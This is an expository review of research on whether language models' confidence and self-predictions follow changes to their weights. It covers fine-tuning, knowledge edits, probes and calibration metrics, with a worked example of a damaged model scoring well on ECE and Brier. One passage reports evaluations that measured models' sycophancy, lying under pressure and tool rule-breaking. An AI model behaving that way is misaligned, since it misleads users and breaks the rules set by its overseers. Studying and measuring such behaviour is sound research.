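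Both brackets can still be positive if the change is confined to one topic. For example, fine-tuning on cardiology might raise confidence by 0.2 on every cardiology question, whether or not the copy learned the answer. If 90% of the gained questions are about cardiology but only 10% of the lost ones are, the contrast is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. The copy's confidence would then reflect what it studied, but not which facts it retained, and anyone with a list of the training topics could make the same prediction. One remedy is to split the facts in a topic at random, teach only half, and compare gained questions with untaught ones from the same topic. Control copies, such as a sham fine-tune, also show how much confidence moves when nothing relevant has changed.

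### Predicting changed behaviour

In an early experiment of this kind, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour, rather than the correctness of its answers. They gave the model a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and asked for a property of the response it would give, such as the second character. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt alone and checked whether its actual response had the predicted property.

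Models were poor at this without training. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about the same as always naming the most common response. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4% of the time on kinds of prompt it had not trained on.

To check for privileged access, the researchers trained a second model on the same records. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. The quantity $D$ from the crossed design is therefore 29.5 percentage points. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still well below Llama's own.

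The advantage was small or absent in some cases. GPT-3.5 predicted its own behavior only 0.8 points better than other models did. Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether Llama would abandon an answer when challenged with a question such as "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted this with 76.5% accuracy, slightly better than Llama's 74.5%. Both models also failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story.

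The researchers then changed the behaviour that the model had to predict. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples included no questions about hypothetical behaviour, but the training altered GPT-4o's responses to other prompts. On prompts where its response had changed, GPT-4o's self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones.

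The strength of the effect depended on the property being predicted. When the question was whether a choice fitted a certain ethical stance, 76.0% of predictions matched the new behaviour and 24.0% matched the old. There were only two possible replies, and the test included only prompts where the reply had changed, so random guessing would match each behaviour about 50% of the time. For the third character of a response, the difference was much smaller, with 24.9% of predictions matching the new behaviour and 18.3% the old.

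This is good evidence that self-predictions can follow a change in the weights, but it doesn't carry over directly to confidence. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its behaviour by internally simulating its answer and then reading off the second character. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so even a perfect simulation wouldn't establish whether the answer was right. They speculate that a model could translate the probability of its simulated answer into a statement of confidence. If so, confidence would follow a change in knowledge only as far as that probability did.

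### Confidence after a knowledge update

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether it could answer a question correctly before it answered. The term "feeling of knowing" comes from psychology, where it means a person's sense that they could answer a question, and its use here doesn't imply that models feel anything. The researchers calculated the model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This measure resembles P(IK), but it uses the model's ordinary output and needs no training.

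They then fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and answers. The table gives accuracy and AUROC before and after this knowledge training. The last column gives AUROC after a further stage in which the models trained on yes-or-no judgements of whether they could answer.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC after judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 0.730 |
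| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, while AUROC fell in six. Most of the falls were small, and the two smallest models started close to chance. But Qwen2.5-3B, which gained the most accuracy, lost nearly all its discrimination. The errors went in both directions. Qwen2.5-7B became more likely to answer "no" about questions it could answer, while Qwen2.5-32B became more likely to answer "yes" about questions it would get wrong.

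AUROC can fall in this way even if confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model has confidence 0.9 on five questions it can answer and 0.4 on five it can't. Its AUROC is 1. Fine-tuning then teaches it three of the five answers it lacked, but its confidence on every question stays the same. It now gets eight questions right and two wrong. Of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 10 and the two tie in 6, so the AUROC is 0.81. We would therefore expect AUROC to fall after an update if confidence still reflects the model's old state.

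Fu and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen2.5-7B in a separate experiment. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and also tested it on 1,000 others:

| | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained questions | 0.680 → 0.874 | 0.702 → 0.458 |
| Held-out questions | 0.672 → 0.546 | 0.688 → 0.519 |

The updated model rated almost every question answerable, including the held-out ones, where it now failed nearly half the time. Its confidence no longer separated right from wrong answers on either set. Other confidence measures did little better. On the trained questions, the probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.590, and measures based on agreement between sampled answers had AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.553.

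The held-out result varies across training runs. Repeating the training with three different random seeds and a larger batch size gave an average held-out AUROC of 0.627 and accuracy of 0.521. AUROC still fell from 0.688, but not to chance.

The model also lost 12.6 points of accuracy on the held-out questions, so the training damaged its capabilities as well as adding knowledge, and its confidence might have deteriorated as part of that damage. Two further tests help to separate the explanations. In one, the researchers used a gentler method of fine-tuning. They sampled the model's own responses, replaced only the wrong answer in each (putting "Jane Austen" where the model had written "Charlotte Brontë", for example), and trained the model on just the replacement words. Accuracy on the trained questions reached 0.966, while held-out accuracy stayed at 0.679. Held-out AUROC still fell from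 0.688 to 0.603, so lost accuracy on held-out questions can't be the whole explanation.

The other test used MEMIT, which edits stored facts by calculating changes to particular weights, without ordinary training. After the researchers edited 200 facts, accuracy on them rose from 0.035 to 0.640, while accuracy on 1,000 unrelated questions barely changed, falling from 0.633 to 0.627. The edit therefore came close to the ideal of changing a few known facts and nothing else. AUROC on the edited facts fell from 0.594 to 0.553, so confidence did little to show which edits had worked. The starting AUROC is very rough because the model had only seven of the 200 facts right before the edit.

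Fu and colleagues offer a possible reason. They corrupted the name in a question, then restored the model's hidden states one layer at a time to find which layers brought back its yes-or-no judgement. The effect peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier research had located factual associations about one-third of the way through. Knowledge training mostly changed the early and middle layers, while judgement training mostly changed the late ones. An update could therefore alter what the model retrieves without adjusting how later layers turn this into a judgement.

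Fine-tuning doesn't always make confidence a worse guide. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence scores before and after fine-tuning, in six models and on three tasks: translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. The study measured how well each score ranked outputs by quality, which it called calibration, though this is closer to discrimination. The ranking got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. However, the near-even split may be partly an artefact. For BART, a small translation model in this test, the published figures are +0.209 for average token probability and −0.208 for average token entropy, and similar pairs of nearly opposite figures appear throughout. Entropy measures uncertainty, so this pattern would be expected if the study didn't reverse entropy's sign to make it a measure of confidence. The study's explanation of the changes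 is more useful. It found that confidence scores also responded to how closely an output resembled the training data, regardless of the output's quality.

### Training the judgement across checkpoints

If confidence does not follow on its own, one can train it to. The obvious method is to record which questions the model answers correctly after the update, then train it to predict these results. Fu and colleagues saw two drawbacks. By then the model can answer most of the questions it was trained on, so nearly every label is "yes". The learned judgement also fits only that version of the model and is out of date after the next update.

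Their alternative was to save a series of checkpoints, copies of the weights at successive moments, during the gentler knowledge training. They tested each checkpoint on every question and recorded whether it answered correctly. A question that the model learned to answer halfway through training has the label "no" at the early checkpoints and "yes" at the later ones. They then trained a single LoRA adapter to predict these labels, attaching it to each checkpoint in turn and keeping the checkpoint's own weights frozen. Because the same question can have different labels at different checkpoints, an adapter that relies only on the question's difficulty cannot predict them all correctly.

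Held-out AUROC rose from 0.603 to 0.770 with this adapter. Across four training runs, AUROC averaged 0.777, with little variation. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for judging correctly and then either answering or explaining why it could not answer. This raised held-out AUROC to 0.809.

Those scores show good discrimination again, but they are no higher than what was possible without any update. EliCal, an existing method for training a model to express confidence, reached 0.810 on the original Qwen2.5-7B but lowered that model's accuracy from 0.672 to 0.622. The full method left accuracy at 0.692.

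The researchers also tested how long the judgement stays accurate as the model learns more. They split the 5,000 questions into three parts and taught them to the model in three rounds. An adapter trained after the first round and then frozen had an AUROC of 0.798, which fell to 0.776 after the second round and 0.754 after the third. The share of questions the model failed that the adapter wrongly judged answerable changed more, rising from 45.5% after the first round to 75.2% after the third. Retraining the adapter each round kept AUROC near 0.80 and lowered that share to 19.5%.

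So the judgement does not keep up with later updates, even after training on many checkpoints. A smaller experiment applied one fixed adapter to a series of checkpoints, with a similar result. AUROC stayed above 0.80 throughout, but on held-out questions the adapter wrongly answered "yes" more often at later checkpoints. It may have learned to recognise how far training had gone, as well as which facts the model had acquired.

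An AUROC of 0.80 at one checkpoint doesn't show whether the model's confidence tracks its own knowledge, because confidence based on how hard questions are for models in general could also reach 0.80. To settle this, we would need to know how confidence changed on questions the model began or stopped answering correctly, particularly those the adapter was not trained on. Fu and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC for each state of the model, but not these changes in confidence.

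Another experiment suggests caution about how much of such a judgement is specific to one model. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers trained copies of three vision-language models to predict accuracy on different kinds of visual task, some from the model's own accuracy and others from another model's. Training on its own results taught a model its overall level of accuracy, but gave none of the three a reliable advantage in predicting which kinds of task were hard for that model in particular. In terms of the three-part sum, the training corrected $s_i$ but added nothing measurable to $k_i(q)$.

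### The moving target

Another complication is that training a model to describe itself also changes the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined this in *Strangers to Themselves*, as part of a larger study of self-description. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations of behaviors such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules when using tools. They then showed each model the exact test items and asked how often it would show the measured behavior.

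The models' estimates of their own behaviour correlated with the measured rates at only 0.24. Estimates of how "capable AI agents in general" would behave did just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35. One of the nine evaluations measured accuracy in different MMLU subjects, where very little of the variation depended on the individual model. Other models' average accuracy predicted a model's own at 0.83, and the researchers estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation was model-specific.

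Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had. The behaviour was a bias towards agreeing, measured as how much more often a model endorses something when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". After training, all four models predicted their own bias much better on 40 categories of question they had not trained on, but the training had also changed the bias.

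The consequence is clearest in Qwen2.5-72B, whose self-predictions after fine-tuning correlated at 0.949 with its old behaviour and 0.851 with its new behaviour. Scoring them against the original records would have overstated its self-knowledge. Gemma-4-31B changed less than half as much, and its two correlations were almost equal, at 0.942 with its old behaviour and 0.949 with its new behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B changed the most. Blandfort and Pawar write that it partly described the model it used to be, but their published correlations, 0.736 with its old behaviour and 0.934 with its new behaviour, suggest the opposite. The four cases establish that fine-tuning can change the behaviour a model has to predict, but not that its self-predictions always lag behind that change.

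Fine-tuning can also make a model's behaviour easier to predict, so better self-predictions don't necessarily show more self-knowledge. On DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias in decisions, fine-tuning raised the correlation between Gemma's self-predictions and its behaviour by 0.408. Predictions based on the other models' average behaviour, which used no information from Gemma, improved by 0.119 because Gemma had become more like those models. Subtracting that improvement leaves a gain of 0.289 that might be self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Llama on the kind of question that Binder and colleagues had used, no gain remained after the same subtraction. This training did raise Llama's accuracy in predicting single responses from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation for its general tendencies only rose from 0.18 to 0.19.

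The same thing happens when the target is correctness, and the effects can be much larger. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained six models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it and passing it to a stronger system. They recorded which problems each model could solve. In one method, they used ordinary fine-tuning on these records, with the right choice as the only output. After this training, the models kept on average 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. OLMo2-7B kept 2.1% in mathematics.

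A model in that condition can accurately predict its old successes while being wrong about nearly everything it now attempts. This happened with Qwen3-4B on science questions, where its choices matched the original records increasingly well as its ability declined. The researchers found this only because they retested every model after training and scored its choices against the new results.

Reinforcement learning avoided most of the damage. The model wrote a short explanation followed by its choice, and received a reward of +1 if the choice matched the record and −1 if it did not. Average performance was 100.8% of its original level in mathematics and 102.0% in science. After this training, 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's choices in mathematics were right, compared with 79.0% for a version fine-tuned on a stronger model's explanations. The fine-tuned version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and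 could solve 81.8%, so its average confidence almost matched its ability. But always choosing to solve would have been right 81.8% of the time, which is more often than its individual choices were.

The success of reinforcement learning does not show that confidence follows ability, because the model's ability hardly changed. Records of what it could solve before training were still mostly correct afterwards, so a model that had memorised which kinds of problem it used to solve would have done well. To test whether confidence follows ability, an experimenter would have to teach such a model new facts after its judgement training, much as Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour after training, and then check whether its confidence rose on the questions it had learned to answer.

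## What a model's confidence may be responding to

A before-and-after experiment succeeds if the copy's confidence rises on questions it has learned to answer, falls on questions it can no longer answer, and both brackets of the contrast are positive. Such a result shows that confidence changed with ability, but fine-tuning changes several things at once, and more than one of them could have caused the change in confidence.

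Fine-tuning may change how a question's topic and wording affect a model's confidence, as with the copy whose confidence rose on every cardiology question. It can also make a name familiar without teaching the fact that a question asks for, so confidence may depend on how famous the people and places in the question are. Training text usually states facts without hedging, and a copy can pick up that tone. Training on an answer also makes the model more likely to repeat it, which raises output consistency. Or the network may contain a representation of whether it knows the answer, which is what people usually mean when they say that a model knows what it knows.

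| Signal | Test | Result if confidence follows this signal |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and wording | Train a classifier that sees only the question | It predicts the model's successes as well as the model's confidence does |
| Fame of entities | Compare known and unknown facts about equally famous entities | Confidence is the same for both |
| Confident tone | Train another copy on equally assertive text about unrelated facts | Its confidence rises on all questions |
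| Output consistency | Find questions on which the instance keeps giving the same wrong answer | Confidence is high |
| Representation of knowing | Alter that representation while the model runs | Confidence changes, although the question is the same |

### What the question alone gives away

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied the first of these tests to experiments in which models had seemed to report their own internal states. One of these experiments came from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.1-8B read short sentences about everyday conduct, such as a parent comforting or insulting a crying baby. The experimenters chose a direction in the space of the model's hidden states and sorted the sentences into two groups by how far their hidden states lay along it. They then showed the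 model some sentences labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which they took as evidence that the model could monitor its own activations.

Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple linear classifier that saw only the input embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each word before the network processes the sentence. This classifier matched or beat the model. They also tested the model on an arbitrary direction, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, which they found by fitting a probe to randomly shuffled labels. On that test, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

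Singh and colleagues got a similar result with an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which measured how strongly a model's hidden states favoured a fact it had learned and how strongly they favoured a false claim in the prompt. The model had to say which of three bands each strength fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the learned fact and 54% about the false claim. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% and 55% of the time. The classifier beat Gemma 3 27B by more, with 57% to 48% on the learned fact and 50% to 42% on the false claim. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picked up how common the names were.

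None of these labels was a confidence score, and a classifier that matches the model's performance shows only that the task can be done without access to hidden states, not that the model lacks such access. But the control is easy to apply to confidence. An experimenter can train a classifier on the text of some questions and the copy's results on them, then test how well it predicts the copy's results on the rest. If the copy's own confidence predicts those results no better, topic and wording are enough to explain how well it predicts them.

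Another approach is to control statistically for surface cues to difficulty, as *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) did using a game in which a model either answers a question or delegates it. The study compared these choices with how spread out the model's answer probabilities were when it had to answer. In most cases, this spread was more strongly related to the choices than to stated confidence. A model's decisions may therefore reflect an internal signal more fully than its stated confidence does.

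### Famous names and a confident tone

A model's confidence may depend on how famous a subject is, because models tend to know more about famous things. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tried to separate fame from knowledge with 100 questions about very famous entities and 100 about very obscure ones, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. Eight models received each question with a document that gave a wrong answer. They wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

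Over all the questions, confidence correlated with fame (r = 0.305), but this came entirely from the gap between famous entities, where models tended to give a 5, and obscure ones, where they tended to give a 3. Among the obscure entities alone, the correlation was −0.005. In this group, confidence correlated weakly with whether the model could answer the question before it saw the document (r = 0.134, or about 2% of the variance). Models with lower confidence were also more likely to accept the document's wrong answer, whereas fame did not predict this.

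GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with fame (0.312) than with prior knowledge of the fact (0.211), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's correlated about equally with both (0.384 and 0.387). The fame and knowledge figures are different kinds of correlation, so small gaps between them mean little.

Jeripity Venkata goes further than the evidence in describing the result for obscure entities as genuine, if weak, introspective access to knowledge of individual facts. All the entities in this group were obscure, so their fame varied too little to predict much. The models had also just written down what they could recall, and could have based their ratings on that text. Some obscure facts are easier than others for every model, and this shared difficulty could account for a correlation as small as 0.134.

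A before-and-after experiment could separate familiarity from knowledge by training a copy of the model on text that mentions a person often but never gives the fact being tested, such as her birthplace. If the copy becomes more confident that it can name her birthplace, the increase comes from familiarity with her name.

A confident tone in the training text should affect stated confidence most directly. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) reports that token probabilities tend to separate right from wrong answers better than confidence expressed in words, so putting confidence into words adds to or loses some of what the network has computed. If fine-tuning raises a copy's stated percentages but not its answer-token probabilities, tone is a likely cause. If both rise, tone may still be the cause, because fine-tuning can inflate token probabilities too. A sham fine-tune should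 therefore match the original training text in style as well as length. Tone could also help explain why the model that Fu and colleagues updated rated nearly every question answerable.

### Firmly held errors

Output consistency is harder to separate from knowledge, because it depends on the instance's weights and usually rises when the instance learns an answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined consistency in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten open models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers held out whole topics for testing, so a model trained on 18 categories of medical question had to predict its accuracy on three others, including ophthalmology.

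They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Instead of sampling many answers to measure output consistency, they calculated it from the probabilities of all the options:

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options, $p$ is the set of probabilities the model gives them, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of those probabilities. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely, because entropy is then at its largest, and 1 when a single option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 otherwise.

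Before training, the models' stated confidence percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter and a linear probe on the final hidden state to predict the original model's accuracy. On the held-out topics, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. This increase reflects both the training and the switch from stated percentages to a probe.

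On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across all ten models, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on academic and medical questions, and 0.27 higher in arithmetic.

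Whether confidence follows accuracy or consistency seems to depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by a single digit, and the models had trained on harder multiplications as well as on additions and subtractions. Ophthalmology, where confidence followed consistency, has less in common with other medical topics. Confidence also followed consistency when models trained on arithmetic were tested on academic and medical questions. Over 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49).

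The two signals also appeared at different stages of training. On academic and medical questions, confidence at first followed consistency, even on the training questions. With more training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on those questions but still followed consistency on held-out topics. The models had learned how well they did on particular questions, which was little help in predicting how well they would do on new topics.

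This explains why a wrong answer that a model reliably repeats gets high confidence. Suppose 80% of a model's firm answers on an unfamiliar topic are right. A probe that can detect whether an answer is firm, but not whether it is true, minimizes its squared error by giving every firm answer, right or wrong, a confidence of about 0.8. On four-option questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the level of chance, although its accuracy on many of them was close to zero. To predict an accuracy of 1%, the probe would need evidence against the option the model favours, and a model with that evidence would probably have favoured another option. Yax and colleagues point out that training text contains falsehoods, which a model can learn as firmly as facts.

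The probe may simply have read the answer probabilities, which the final hidden state encodes almost directly. To check this, the researchers retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On academic and medical questions, confidence followed consistency as closely as before, but in arithmetic the advantage for accuracy shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. Consistency can therefore be predicted before the network produces its output. However, the researchers did not test whether one model could predict another's consistency, so the probes may partly have learned which questions models in general answer inconsistently.

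Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a related pattern in models without this kind of training. When models could either commit to an answer or opt out, their stated confidence tracked that choice more closely than whether the answer was right.

Confidence based on output consistency can pass the before-and-after test. A copy that learns a fact goes from giving varied answers to giving one consistently, and a copy that forgets a fact often does the opposite, so confidence moves in the right direction in both cases. To test whether confidence tracks consistency or correctness, an experimenter could teach a copy true answers to some questions and false answers to others, repeating each equally often. Confidence that tracks consistency would rise equally on both. The false answers should conflict with something else the model knows.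 For example, a false birth year could be later than the year the model knows the person died. Otherwise, the model would have no way to detect that the answers are false, and high confidence in them would not indicate poor self-assessment.

### Does output consistency count as self-knowledge?

Yax and colleagues argue that following output consistency is first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own current state and can do so on topics it has never trained on. They call the other ability they found, predicting accuracy in arithmetic, third-person metacognition, because an outsider with the same record of right and wrong answers could learn to do it too. Their best argument is that no mind or machine can compare its beliefs with the truth directly. It can only check how firmly it holds them and whether they agree with one another. They cite Caziot and Mamassian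 (2021), who found that people's confidence in what they perceive also reflects self-consistency more than accuracy. If that counts as metacognition in people, failing to detect firmly held errors is not enough to rule it out in a model.

Comşa and Shanahan (2025) proposed an even more inclusive definition, on which a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. The patient correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but he learned of it in the same way as anyone else in the room. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party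 could use with the same amount of computation or less. They argue mainly on practical grounds that asking a model about itself adds nothing if an outside evaluator can get the same information with no more computation.

They tested this on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their judgements of their own temperature were also no more accurate than other models' judgements from the same prompt and sentence. This is weak evidence about confidence, because uncertainty about an answer arises inside the network, while software applies the temperature setting after the network has calculated its probabilities.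 The resulting words are therefore the network's only evidence of its temperature.

Under Song and colleagues' definition, whether a model has privileged access to its output consistency depends on what the outsider can see. In the multiple-choice experiment, anyone with access to the answer probabilities can calculate consistency exactly from one run of the model, and reading the trained probe also takes one run, so the model has no advantage and therefore no privileged access. A user who sees only text would have to ask the same question perhaps 30 times and, for free-form answers, decide which ones mean the same thing. If a model could report its consistency accurately in a single run, it would have privileged access relative to that user, because it would need far fewer runs.

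Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard that requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. The report must come from a representation *about* another of the model's representations. In their example, a model uses its hidden states to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody would say that it is introspecting on them. A simple mechanism that turns concentrated answer probabilities into a high number might not meet this standard, even if the number were always accurate.

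The weaker sense of self-knowledge, in which confidence tracks output consistency, is the more useful one for comparing instances. Output consistency changes when an instance learns or forgets something, while the difficulty of a question stays the same. A user deciding whether to trust an answer also doesn't need the model to have a second-order representation. But consistency measures how settled an answer is, so it will mislead the user whenever the model has settled on a false one.

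### Changing the signal inside the model

All the evidence so far is correlational. To find out what a confidence report depends on, researchers can change something inside the model and see whether the report changes.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the researchers compared the model's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the answer options in a separate run. In another, the model chose whether to answer a question or delegate it. Stated confidence already matched uncertainty better than chance in the pretrained model, and the match improved with instruction tuning and again with LoRA fine-tuning. Training on the delegation task alone also carried over to stated confidence. Because the labels in that task were only "answer" or "delegate", a learned habit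 of confident wording would not easily explain this transfer.

The researchers then changed the model's hidden states along directions related to uncertainty, which altered its confidence reports but left the accuracy of its answers largely intact. Changing a direction that controlled only how confident the model sounded could have the same effect, but the directions behind its confidence reports also aligned with those for the certainty of its answers. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) makes a similar case for a larger model. In both studies, uncertainty means how spread out the answer probabilities are, so high uncertainty is the same as low output consistency. The studies support the view that confidence draws on an internal signal, but they don't show that this signal can distinguish a consistent error from a known fact.

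Interventions can also produce false positives. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude models could sometimes detect when he added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on other models and added a condition in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as interference with their activations. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. A drop in confidence after an intervention could likewise be a reaction to disrupted activations in general.

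Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, designed two tests that can catch this problem. They trained small Llama and Gemma models to report internal values much simpler than confidence, such as the activation of a single neuron at a particular word. The first test uses the value that occurs naturally, and in the second the researchers replace it with another value while the model is running. If a model passes only the first test, its report relies on something correlated with the value and not on the value itself, which the researchers call a causal bypass. A model that passes only the second is probably detecting unusual values.

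Ordinary fine-tuning produced this bypass. The reports matched natural values closely, but they were unrelated to the replaced values for neurons in late layers at words before the end of the text. Reports on early layers were better, with correlations up to 0.86 near the end of the text. Including replaced values in the training fixed most of the problem, because the model could no longer work out the right number from the surrounding text. This training also made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar material, such as Bengali text, but the ability did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training set.

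A confidence score can also have a causal bypass. For example, a model that has learned from its record that it does well in anatomy can give accurate confidence there without using any sign that it has retrieved a particular answer. Tang and colleagues set a neuron to a chosen value, but nobody can do that with a model's knowledge of a fact. The nearest equivalent is to add or remove the fact and leave the question unchanged. Fu and colleagues' training across checkpoints used this principle and had a similar limit, because the judgement became less accurate after later updates.

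## How lost ability can pass for good calibration

Teaching or removing one fact should change a model's confidence in one answer. Damage usually removes much more, and a copy that has lost most of its ability can score as better calibrated than the original without having any self-knowledge. For example, if a copy can only guess among four equally probable options, its confidence and accuracy are both 25%.

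### Example 1: a copy that guesses

In this invented example, a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer token for its chosen option. The original model answers 500 questions with confidence 0.95 and gets 425 of them right (85%). It answers the other 500 with confidence 0.75 and gets 275 right (55%).

Fine-tuning then damages a copy so badly that nothing in a question makes one option more probable than another. The copy gives each option a probability of 0.25, with a negligible excess on the one it picks, and it answers 250 of the 1,000 questions correctly.

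| | Original | Damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The useless copy has better ECE and Brier scores. Its confidence would match its accuracy with any number of options; with five, for example, both would be 0.20. Of the scores in the table, only accuracy and AUROC show the damage.

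### Why the Brier score prefers the guesser

The copy gets its perfect ECE in the same way as the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The Brier score also depends on discrimination, so it ought to be harder to fool. To see why it fails here, it helps to split it into three parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did for weather forecasts in 1973:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

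The symbols are the same as in the formula for ECE, and $a$ is the overall accuracy. Calibration error is like ECE but squares the gaps. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence, so it is high when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Outcome variance depends only on how often the model is right. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence, as they do here.

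| | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0250 | 0.0225 | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| Original, recalibrated | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.2100 | 0.1875 |
| Damaged copy | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The copy loses all its resolution, which by itself would raise its Brier score by 0.0225. But its accuracy has also changed, which lowers its outcome variance from 0.21 to 0.1875 and cancels the increase. The recalibrated original in the middle row reports 0.85 and 0.55 instead of 0.95 and 0.75, so it is perfectly calibrated too, yet its score is the same as that of a copy that can only guess.

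Outcome variance is largest when a model is right half the time, and it falls equally on either side of that point. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the example of outcome rates of 0.1 and 0.9, which both produce a variance of 0.09. A drop in accuracy from 75% to 25% therefore leaves the variance term of the Brier score unchanged, and a drop from 70% to 25% improves it.

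The effect can easily outweigh real differences in calibration. Hoessly calculates that raising the true probability of an event from 0.1 to 0.2 worsens a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.07, while misjudging a fixed probability by 0.1 worsens it by only 0.01. He concludes that Brier scores from datasets with different outcome rates aren't comparable. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives a similar warning about differences in how common a condition is among the cases tested.

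Brier scores on correctness are not directly comparable between instances of different accuracy, even when the instances answer the same questions. The outcome being scored is whether the instance itself was right, so the outcome rate is the model's own accuracy, which damage changes. In medicine, by contrast, the outcome rate depends on the patients.

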